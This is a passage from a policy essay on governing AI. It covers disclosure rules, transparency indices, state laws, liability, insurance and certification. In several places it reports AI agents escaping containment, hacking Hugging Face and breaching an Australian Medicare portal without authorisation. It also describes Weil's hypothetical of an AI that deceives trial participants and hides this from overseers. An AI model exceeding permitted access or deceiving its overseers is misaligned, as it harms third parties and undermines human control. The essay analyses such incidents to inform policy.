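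A developer can also update a model overnight without changing its name, and the old test results may no longer apply. The risk also depends on the tools a model can use. If a model that can only write text suggests a command that might delete the wrong folder, the user can ignore it, but the same model with control of the computer can run the command itself. Companies that build apps on someone else's model add their own tools and instructions, so the original developer's label may not describe the app.

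Rare failures are especially hard to measure. If testers hold *n* conversations and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a chatbot fails less than once in a million conversations, they would need about three million conversations without a failure. A service that handles a billion conversations could still fail almost 1,000 times at that rate. The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, which is doubtful when real users include lonely teenagers and people trying to get around safeguards.

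A test score can also be too high because of train-test overlap, which means that the model's training data included some of the test questions. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a 100-question medical test without having been trained on them, but its training data contained 30 of them along with the answers. It will get those 30 right and 60% of the other 70, for a score of 72. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 AI companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much overlap there was.

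Outsiders can question a chatbot, but they often can't repeat the developer's tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results but usually say too little about their methods for others to reproduce the results. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before its release.

### How much do companies disclose?

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards and similar reports, which can be long and informative but still leave out a great deal. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, covered the model's abilities, limitations and safety work. But according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the report omitted the model's size and architecture, the computing power used to train it, and how the company built the training data.

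The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company up to 100 points, one for each question it answers adequately in public. The questions cover topics such as training data sources, risk test results and whether the company reports major security incidents. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025.

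IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and the effects of that use.

The fall in scores since 2024 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the researchers changed the questions in 2025 and added companies they hadn't scored before. But the new questions don't explain the whole fall, since Meta dropped from 60 to 31 while Amazon lost only two points under the same changes. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

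The index is useful for finding out whether people outside a company could judge whether its model is safe. It doesn't measure safety itself, so a company could score 100 by fully describing a dangerous model, or zero by saying nothing about a very safe one.

### What does the law require?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, much like Perault's fact sheet. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were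 involved. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

These large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is too dangerous and what they do if it is. If they change the framework in an important way, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds each company to its own promises without setting a common safety standard. Lawfare notes that some developers, such as Anthropic, were already publishing detailed risk assessments voluntarily, and that the law also covers those that had not followed best practices.

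New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the state narrowed the original version to bring it closer to California's law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement team in November 2026 and that a new office had opened registration for large developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

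The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. They must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
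| What the public gets | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | Different rules |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

These disclosures give users little help in choosing a chatbot. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong doses of medicine in separate conversations doesn't meet this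 definition. The developer doesn't have to report how often that happens, though it's one of the things a user would most like to know.

The developer also explains in its own framework how it decides when an updated model has changed enough to need a new report. The report can come out at the same time as the model, so even an expert may have no chance to read it before people start using the product.

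Under SB 53, California's first AI safety law, a developer has to report a loss of control only if the model kills or injures someone, does catastrophic damage, or deceives the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, California decided that the incident didn't meet this threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

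Defenders of these laws see them as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. That's a sensible reason to require disclosure as preparation for other policies, but it doesn't imply that users are safe in the meantime.

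### Three ways a disclosure rule can fail

The impact gap is one of three that Shen and colleagues found between what rules on training data promise and what they deliver.

The specification gap arises when a law requires developers to disclose the wrong facts. A separate California law, AB 2013, for example, requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information. Most people would want to know whether it includes *their* information, and for that they would need a tool to search the data for their own name or documents. Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires such a tool, and it would be costly to provide.

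The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes sure that a disclosure is true. American food labels, which AI labels are supposed to imitate, have this problem. In 1994 the FDA tested a random sample of foods and found that 48% had labels with the wrong vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the US Department of Agriculture later stopped this random testing. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

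Training data is harder to check than vitamins, and AB 2013 doesn't assign any agency to check it. The likely penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, under California's general law on unfair competition. Honest disclosure can cost much more, because a developer that admits to training on copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. A company that thinks only about money may well risk the penalty rather than disclose.

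A disclosure can be relevant and true and still not have its intended effect. When the United States made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it, because companies were less likely to get into trouble for declaring sesame unnecessarily than for failing to declare it. Some bakeries added sesame on purpose so that they could declare it and stop worrying about traces. People with the allergy were warned, but they had fewer foods to choose from.

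An AI developer could do the same by declaring its chatbot unsuitable for any medical, legal or financial question. The disclaimer would cost almost nothing and would help the company in court, but people would keep asking those questions, and the company would have less reason to improve the answers. Disclosure also can't help people switch to a better product if there isn't one. For example, Shen and colleagues point out that any model that writes news well may need to be trained on copyrighted material.

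### Were the facts about clinical AI meant for doctors?

System cards can be worth having even if users rarely read them, as long as someone else does. In medicine, for example, a federal rule from late 2023 required the companies that supply hospitals with electronic health records to disclose 31 standard facts about each AI tool in their software that helps with clinical decisions. These included what data the developer used, whether anyone had tested the tool independently, how well it performed, when the developer would update it and what it shouldn't be used for.

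In January 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed to drop the requirement to disclose 31 facts about an algorithm, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. It had not finalized the change as of August. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion piece by the company founder Michael Craige, argues that the department misunderstood who the facts were for. Craige says they were meant for the people who buy a hospital's software and the committees that check its quality, who need the same facts from every seller to compare products. He says doctors were never going to read them with a patient in the room.

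Craige adds that dropping the rule would move the work to the buyers. Suppose a developer needs 200 hours to compile the facts. If 500 hospitals each spent 40 hours looking for them, they would spend 20,000 hours in total. A small hospital might not try, and any hospital that did might fail, because some of the facts are known only to the developer.

This is a strong argument, but Craige doesn't give evidence that hospitals used the facts to reject bad tools. The department may be right that nobody has demonstrated a benefit. But researchers should look for one in purchasing decisions, because a study of whether doctors read the facts would miss it.

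The disclosures also matter more because official review is patchy. The FDA had authorised more than 1,450 medical devices that use AI by the end of 2025, and randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them. Many other clinical tools, including chatbots based on general-purpose models, often fall outside the FDA's authority.

### When can an expert reader protect everyone else?

A hospital committee that rejects a dangerous tool protects every patient, including those who have never heard of AI. This works because the committee understands the documents and controls the purchase. Other organisations can do the same. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, includes a check of each model's documentation against the EU's code of practice. It warns that if a developer documents a model badly, the institution adopting it has to assess the risks itself.

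Companies seem to disclose more when they sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that do so earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models, such as data and computing power. Four companies are too few to prove much, and they may differ from the others in other ways. But one would expect this pattern if business customers ask questions before they sign a contract and ordinary users don't.

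The public has no central buyer that can reject a chatbot on everyone's behalf. People who download one depend on journalists and researchers, who can embarrass the company that made it. A newspaper story about a chatbot that encourages self-harm can lead the developer to fix it within days, which also protects people who never saw the story.

Reading the documents takes a lot of work, however. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a study in which the non-profit Partnership on AI went through more than 150 documents to see how well 13 developers were reporting the effects of their models. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. AI agents helped find information, but people still had to check every item. By the time such a study comes out, the companies may have replaced the models in it.

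Even experts can't evaluate information that is withheld from them. Developers can black out parts of their SB 53 reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, although they must describe what they removed and why. Some redaction is necessary to avoid helping attackers. The safety incident reports that developers send to California are also exempt from the state's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get a yearly summary of these reports, but it won't name the companies. A journalist could learn, for example, that there were six serious incidents, but not which companies were involved.

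Someone also has to be able to check what the company says. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, but the state can punish a false statement only if it discovers that the statement is false. *Trust but Verify* calls on California to build its capacity to evaluate models, and New York has announced a research centre that will itself examine AI systems, as CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports.

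The expert reader's interests also have to match the user's. A hospital wants tools that don't harm its patients, partly because the patients can sue. An employer choosing software to screen job applicants might read the documentation carefully and still buy a tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, as long as enough good ones get through.

### What can the government make a company say?

In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech also limits what the government can force people and companies to say. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Requiring a company to state an opinion or take a position on a disputed question must pass a much harder test. Two 2024 decisions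 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show where these rules make it difficult to require disclosures about AI.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade association of technology companies challenged a California law on children's online safety. The law required businesses to write a report on each online service likely to be used by children, assessing whether it could expose children to harmful material and how the business would reduce the risk. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give their opinion on what might harm children and pushed them to censor material on the state's behalf. The court didn't think keeping the reports confidential solved the problem.

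In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that made large platforms report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A lower court had treated these reports as ordinary factual disclosure. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that people dispute what counts as hate speech, so a company that has to explain its policy in those terms is taking a side in a political dispute. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

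Both were early rulings about what the companies were likely to prove, and both laws dealt with what people say online. A court might see a report on whether a model can help build a weapon as more like a car safety report. SB 53 also lets developers describe their methods in their own words. But it requires them to publish their judgment of risks that experts disagree about, and a developer could argue that such a judgment is an opinion.

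Courts can also block a required warning because the science behind it is disputed, even if the subject isn't political. In 2023 the same court ruled that California couldn't make sellers of the weedkiller glyphosate warn that it might cause cancer. An agency of the World Health Organization had classed it as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed. Many claims about AI are at least as disputed, such as the claims that companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier and that a future model could escape human control.

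The legally safest label would therefore report only results that both sides accept. A state could probably require a developer to publish that its chatbot wrongly answered 20 out of 100 questions about combining medicines on a named public test. It would have more trouble requiring the words "dangerous for medical advice". But the research on food found that people respond more to a clear verdict than to a number. The government can publish its own verdict without making the company repeat it, but then users have to look for it.

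## Which AI risks fall on people who never chose them?

Even if a developer published everything worth knowing about an AI model and every user understood it, some users would still choose things that hurt other people. They wouldn't be making a mistake about their own interests.

### A good deal for the user

Suppose a tool is worth $50 to its user but causes $5 of expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability) to the user and $100 to other people. The user comes out $45 ahead and adopts the tool, while society as a whole loses $55. Chile's cereal warnings worked by correcting shoppers' beliefs about harm to themselves. A label can't work that way here, because the user has no false beliefs to correct.

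Disclosure can also lead developers to improve the product, but only in ways that users will pay for. Suppose a developer could spend 3 per user to cut each user's expected harm from 5 to 1. Informed users would pay up to 4 more for the safer version, so the developer would make it. Steven Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a riskier one, so the firm has the right incentive to make its products safe even if nobody can sue.

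That is a good argument for disclosure where only customers get hurt. If spending the same 3 per user instead cut the harm to strangers from 100 to 20, society would gain a net 77 per user, but a self-interested user would pay nothing extra for it. A developer that spent the money anyway would just have higher costs than its rivals.

### One user in ten million

A very small share of users can cause serious harm to others. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and each independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of using it for something terrible. The expected number of users who do so is ten. If *p* is each user's chance and *N* is the number of users, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 99.995%.

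If ten misuses are expected, halving the number of users cuts that to five but lowers the chance of at least one misuse only to 99.3%. The developer would have to lose about 99% of its users to get that chance below 10%. Halving the number of users is well worth it if each misuse is a fraud, but it hardly helps if a single misuse could start an epidemic.

A warning would do even less, because it would deter honest users, while criminals would learn only that the tool works. If it deters half the honest users and no criminals, the remaining 50 million users are on average twice as likely to be dangerous, and the chance of a serious misuse is still 99.995%. Warnings could do more to prevent careless mistakes. Someone who gives an AI agent access to a company's files without realising that it can delete them might well stop after a clear warning.

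Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and the overall risk depends heavily on it. It should count only misuses that wouldn't have happened without the model, since some attackers could have done the same harm using a search engine. If *p* were one in ten billion, the chance of a serious misuse among 100 million users would be only 1%.

### Who bears which risk?

| Risk | Who mainly bears it | Example |
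|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | The user, or mixed if the user acts for others | Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved customer about refunds |
| Emotional dependence | Mixed: the user, then family and friends | A Florida mother sued Character.AI in 2024 after her son's suicide |
| Privacy of third parties | Others | A woman is suing xAI over sexualised images of her |
| Impersonation and fraud | Others | Staff at the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues |
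| Cyberattack | Others | Anthropic reported in 2025 that state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations |
| Biological misuse | Others | No publicly confirmed attack |
| Harm by autonomous agents | Mixed: the user, or others | An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 |
| Many systems failing together | Mixed: users and everyone who relies on them | No clear AI case, but automated trading worsened the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares |
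| Loss of control | Everyone | No catastrophe, but OpenAI models under test broke out of containment |

Most of these examples are tiny compared with the worst version of the risk. The Character.AI and xAI cases began as allegations not yet tested in court.

Even the risks at the top of the table don't fall only on the user. When a parent asks a chatbot about a child's dose, the child bears the risk. When an employer screens applicants with AI, the employer is what the AI Now Institute calls a user and the applicants are "subjects", who bear most of the harm if the tool is bad. Emotional dependence can harm others too, because flattery that makes a user less willing to apologise after a quarrel also hurts the other person.

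In the xAI case, which the National Law Review describes, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at other users' request. Those users presumably got what they wanted, so telling them more about the product wouldn't have protected her. She is suing only the company that made the tool, and she argues, among other things, that its design was defective.

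Fraud is unusual among these risks because information can help the victim. A person who knows that criminals can fake a colleague's face may hang up and call the colleague back. The intended victim may never have used the AI product, so this supports public education rather than a notice on the product.

OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the Medicare breach happened when its models entered government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the agents didn't reach individuals' medical records, and that the government didn't hear about the breach for almost three months. Nobody outside the company had chosen to run these agents, so no warning to users could have prevented the breach. A rule requiring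 approval before release wouldn't have prevented it either, unless it also covered what developers do with models during training and testing.

The same is true of the break-in at Hugging Face. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) says that the models involved, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, were working on a benchmark at the time. They did harm during an ordinary assignment, without a malicious user.

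Joint failure is harder to see because it can happen even when every user chooses well. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system that goes wrong on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital has trouble on a typical day and can send its patients elsewhere. If all the hospitals pick the same system because it has the best record, all 100 have trouble at once on three or four days a year, and the patients have nowhere to go. Each hospital has the same number of failures in both cases. No single hospital could fix this by reading the documentation more carefully, and one that switched to a worse system for variety would take a risk for everyone else's benefit.

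In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that individual rights can't solve structural problems like this. They draw on thirty years of privacy law, in which giving people "control" over their data often led them to do what companies wanted. They also count audits and certifications as half measures unless lawmakers back them with binding rules.

### Would users hold back for other people's sake?

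People sometimes give things up to protect strangers, and a full account of the harm might persuade some users to do so. In the tool example, the user would gain 45 and others would lose 100, so a user who gives a stranger's loss at least 45% as much weight as their own would not use the tool. That is a demanding standard for strangers, though many people would meet it for a neighbour's child.

The problem gets harder when the harm is unlikely or spread across many people. If a million people share a loss of 100, each loses a ten-thousandth of a unit, and the user may never think of them. In principle, the victims could offer the user 46 to stop and still save 54 between them. But a million strangers can't strike such a bargain the way two neighbours can, especially if they don't know that the user exists.

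Concern for others also does not prevent rare misuse, such as an attack on a hospital, because the users who hold back out of concern would never have carried out such an attack.

### Do customers punish a firm that hurts somebody else?

A developer might take care because a scandal would be bad for business. Pollution offers a test of this, since a factory's neighbours are often not its customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compares the fall in market value of companies that broke environmental law with the fines, damages and clean-up costs they faced. Their shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, so investors apparently didn't expect many customers to leave.

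Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reran the analysis on the original cases and got the same answer. In more recent cases, share prices fell by less, and the average reputational penalty was again too small to detect.

These studies suggest that a company's reputation suffers mainly when it lets its customers down, so if the law imposes no penalty for harming strangers, the market probably won't either. After the Medicare breach, it wasn't clear that OpenAI had broken an Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). However, an average can hide a few disasters that ruin a company, and an AI scandal would attract more attention than a routine spill. Customers may also reason that a developer whose agents stray into a government portal could be careless with their own data.

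### Could lawsuits make developers pay?

A more direct remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm its tool does to strangers. If the developer had to pay for the 100 of harm, it would have to charge at least that much for a tool whose user gains only 45, and nobody would buy it. A tool that did only 20 of harm would still sell, as it should.

The law has two main ways to make a company pay for harm it causes. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than the courts expect, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of someone hit by rubble from a nearby dynamite blast, who can claim compensation even if the blaster took reasonable precautions. He thinks strict liability should also apply to the most capable AI.

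In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If an accident does harm *h*, say $10 million, society should want the lowest total of care spending and expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

| Spent on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
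| $600,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $900,000 |

A company that never pays for accidents will spend nothing on preventing them. Under strict liability, it pays for all the accidents it causes, so it spends $200,000 on prevention. Negligence leads to the same spending if courts set the standard of care at $200,000, because a company that meets the standard doesn't have to pay for accidents. But courts then have to determine the right level of care and what the company actually did.

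Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow. If the product is worth $500,000 before safety costs and still does $400,000 of expected harm after $200,000 of precautions, society would be $100,000 better off without it. A careful company would still release it under negligence, because it would keep $300,000, but not under strict liability, because paying for the harm would leave it with a $100,000 loss. Shavell adds that negligence also fails to account for anything courts find hard to write into a standard, such as research. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows the best precautions.

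Strict liability also helps victims who can't get evidence from inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a campaign group, would impose it on US developers of frontier models for catastrophic harm. In its summary of the bill, the institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is in the developers' laboratories. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can't test or fix the underlying model.

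### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in a law journal in 1984) identifies four conditions that determine whether society should rely on lawsuits or on safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Liability works better if companies know more about the risk than officials do. Regulation works better if companies couldn't pay for the harm or could escape being sued. The fourth condition is the cost of running each system. These conditions apply very differently to two AI risks.

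| Condition | A chatbot gives wrong doses | A model helps someone start an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer | The developer about the model, governments about pathogens and attackers |
| Could the developer pay? | Usually | No |
| Would victims sue and win? | Only if they trace the harm to the chatbot | Only if investigators trace the attack to the model |
| What does it cost to run? | A lawsuit for each victim | Nothing until the disaster, whereas regulation costs money every year |

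The first case suits liability fairly well. In a small example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay the customer about C$800. The third condition is the weak point. The AI Now Institute expects proof of causation to be a significant barrier in AI cases. Strict liability doesn't remove that barrier, because the victim must still show what caused the harm.

Shavell proposes raising damages when harm often goes untraced. If each victim suffers harm *h* and only a fraction *q* win their cases, each award should be *h*/*q*. Suppose a wrong dose does $20,000 of harm and one victim in 20 wins. If awards only match the harm, the developer expects to pay $1,000 per victim. Courts would have to award $400,000 to make it pay for the full harm on average. Shavell also cites estimates that for each dollar a victim receives, the lawyers, courts and time of those involved cost another dollar or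 more. Ordinary insurance would compensate victims more cheaply, so liability is worth the extra expense only if it makes products safer.

The epidemic looks much more like the hazards to health and the environment that Shavell thought the law should restrict directly.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most its $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It could halve the risk for $200 million. That would cut the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected loss by only $25 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't do it.

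One of the findings in the Future of Life Institute's bill is that a frontier model could do more damage than any victim or smaller company could absorb or insure. A large enough catastrophe would also exceed what the developer could absorb or insure, so victims could not recover full damages even under strict liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil estimates that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes this large.

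In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. This counts as a near miss because the system evidently wasn't doing what its owners wanted, and it could have hidden that until it was able to do something much worse.

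Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost is $2 billion, and Weil would let each participant recover another $20 million as punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still has money and courts can still collect it.

A $2 billion award is right only if every deployment this risky leads to a lawsuit. If only one in five produces a near miss that somebody can sue over, the developer expects to pay $400 million for a $2 billion risk. Under Shavell's *h*/*q* rule, the award would have to be $10 billion, which many developers couldn't pay either.

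American law also restricts such awards. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and Weil's award is 200 times. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could adapt the rules, but a statute can't override a constitutional limit.

One objection is that a jury would be guessing at the 0.2%. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk, including approval, needs such an estimate, and that a jury makes it after seeing how a particular system failed. An official deciding before release has less evidence. This is a fair reply to anyone who favours approval, but an official who guesses too high delays a product, whereas a jury can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before it meets.

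Weil admits that his scheme depends on warning shots, failures that do modest harm but reveal a large risk. The Medicare breach was such a warning shot, but the agents took no medical records, and the information they did take has since become public. Hardly anyone has a loss to sue over, so there may be no lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages.

### Would insurers do the checking?

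Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with the minimum coverage rising as models gain dangerous abilities. An insurer would want evidence of safety before it sold a policy, and a developer would start paying premiums for its risks as soon as it released a model. If no insurer would offer an affordable policy and investors wouldn't put up the money instead, the developer couldn't release the model.

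He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. In practice it is close to regulatory approval, except that an insurance company decides instead of an agency. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it should be less willing than a timid official to refuse a safe product, and less willing than an official captured by industry to pass a dangerous one. But it has reason to care only about harm up to the policy limit, and a $10 billion policy would cover just 1% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

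For now, many insurers would rather avoid AI risks than study them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from companies' policies. Those are general business policies, and specialist insurers may still offer separate cover.

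Insurance also can't replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance alone probably wouldn't make companies bear the cost of their risks. A company has little reason to insure against harm it isn't legally liable for.

People who take catastrophic risk seriously disagree mainly over which tool should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits as a way to fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. They suggest learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power companies buy insurance but capped their liability. In reply, Weil objects that a cap leaves the public with the worst part of the risk. That may be acceptable for reactors, which engineers know how to make safe, but he thinks AI developers need to face the threat of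 liability for harms beyond any cap.

He accepts that lawsuits can't address some harms. If one company publishes a model, foreign rivals learn from it, and a third company then rushes out something dangerous to stay ahead, no court will blame the first company. Liability also can't do much about a foreign state that steals a model or a developer that moves abroad.

Shavell (1984) argues in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because each covers some of the other's failures. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little, while companies that cause harm may escape lawsuits or lack the money to pay damages. For AI, combining the two could mean setting a basic safety rule for the largest risks and using the threat of lawsuits to make developers look for precautions that the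 rule's writers hadn't thought of.

### What if the catastrophe is unlikely?

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his work, Weil says that most objections concern the likelihood of catastrophe or the politics, not the legal reasoning. Doubts about likelihood matter because the case for strong measures depends on the odds. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The rule is worth having if the yearly risk is above 0.2%, so someone who puts the risk at 1% should support it, while someone who puts it at 0.01% should think the money is better spent elsewhere.

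Another critic, Kevin Frazier, fears that different liability rules in every state would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers most. He also thinks it is too early to rely on ordinary lawsuits while people are still working out what careful AI development looks like. Weil (2025) sets out to rebut his argument in *The Case for AI Liability*. The second objection is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because only negligence requires a standard of care.

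In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They also think a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. An email asking someone to click a link could be marketing or fraud, and the model that writes it lacks the information to distinguish them. A spam filter or a bank's payment check is better placed to catch the fraud, and it works whichever model the criminal used.

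Defences against rare misuse can reduce the risk as much as restricting access to AI. Suppose ten of 100 million users attempt something terrible, and vaccines, patched software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA stop 99% of attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds falls from near certainty to about 10%. Cutting the number of users by 99% would achieve the same reduction, but it would take the tool away from nearly all the honest users. These defences also protect against misuse of models from countries where no approval body or court has any power.

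But the same arithmetic also supports putting safeguards in the model. If those safeguards independently stopped 99% of the attempts, the chance of a success would fall to about 0.1%. Defences are also slow to build for some threats, particularly new diseases, and much of the cost falls on hospitals and other potential victims who never chose the risk. The breaches at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal both happened while OpenAI was still testing its models, so slow adoption may not leave time to prepare.

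Defenders also need to hear about new dangers in time. ABC News reports that Australia's planned AI regulator would enforce a requirement to notify the government quickly when a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Such a notice could have helped the Medicare portal's operators in June.

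## What would central certification of AI require, and where could it fail?

A government that hears about a dangerous model after an incident can only limit the damage, while an approval body could in principle prevent the model's release. But approval has likely failures of its own, and they should count against it just as unread notices have counted against disclosure. Officials can test for the wrong danger, trust the wrong tester or give in to pressure.

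| What approval needs | How it works for a drug | Why it is harder for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | One compound, at a stated dose, for a stated illness | A model has countless uses, and its developer can change it overnight |
| Tests that predict harm | Trials compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't | Few tests have a known link to harm after release |
| Independent testers | The company runs the trials and FDA staff examine the data | Most of the experts work for the developers |
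| Power to refuse | A company can't sell the drug without approval | No US law gives anyone this power over AI models as such |
| Monitoring after release | Doctors and companies report side effects | Harm can look like the user's own mistake |

### What carries over from drug approval?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the FDA as a model for AI in *Safe before sale* (2023). It wanted developers to prove safety to a regulator, with evaluations and audits continuing throughout a model's life. The AI Now Institute also studied the FDA but was more guarded, finding that this kind of regulation suits some parts of the AI industry better than others.

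The burden of proof is the part of drug regulation that carries over best to AI, because AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it produces evidence, so it has a strong reason to run the trials. With ephedra, the burden fell on the FDA, which spent years trying to prove danger while the seller held thousands of complaints.

The FDA can weigh a blood-pressure drug's benefit to patients against its side effects because the company applies to sell it for a specific use. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, and so no single benefit to weigh, since it might plan one person's meals and check another person's contract. Officials could instead certify particular uses, such as deciding which hospital patients a doctor sees first. Or they could test the model itself for a few severe dangers, for example by measuring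 how much it helps someone build a weapon.

The second approach would reveal almost nothing about the quality of the model's medical advice, but users might not realise this. If they saw that the government had approved a chatbot, some would assume that officials had checked its answers about medicines, and would be less careful.

Certifiers would also have to deal with updates, a problem the FDA has partly solved. The maker of an AI medical device can get a plan of changes approved in advance, and then doesn't have to apply again for each change that fits the plan. This works better for a tool with one job and a measurable error rate than for a frontier model, because a new version of a frontier model may have abilities that the developer didn't predict.

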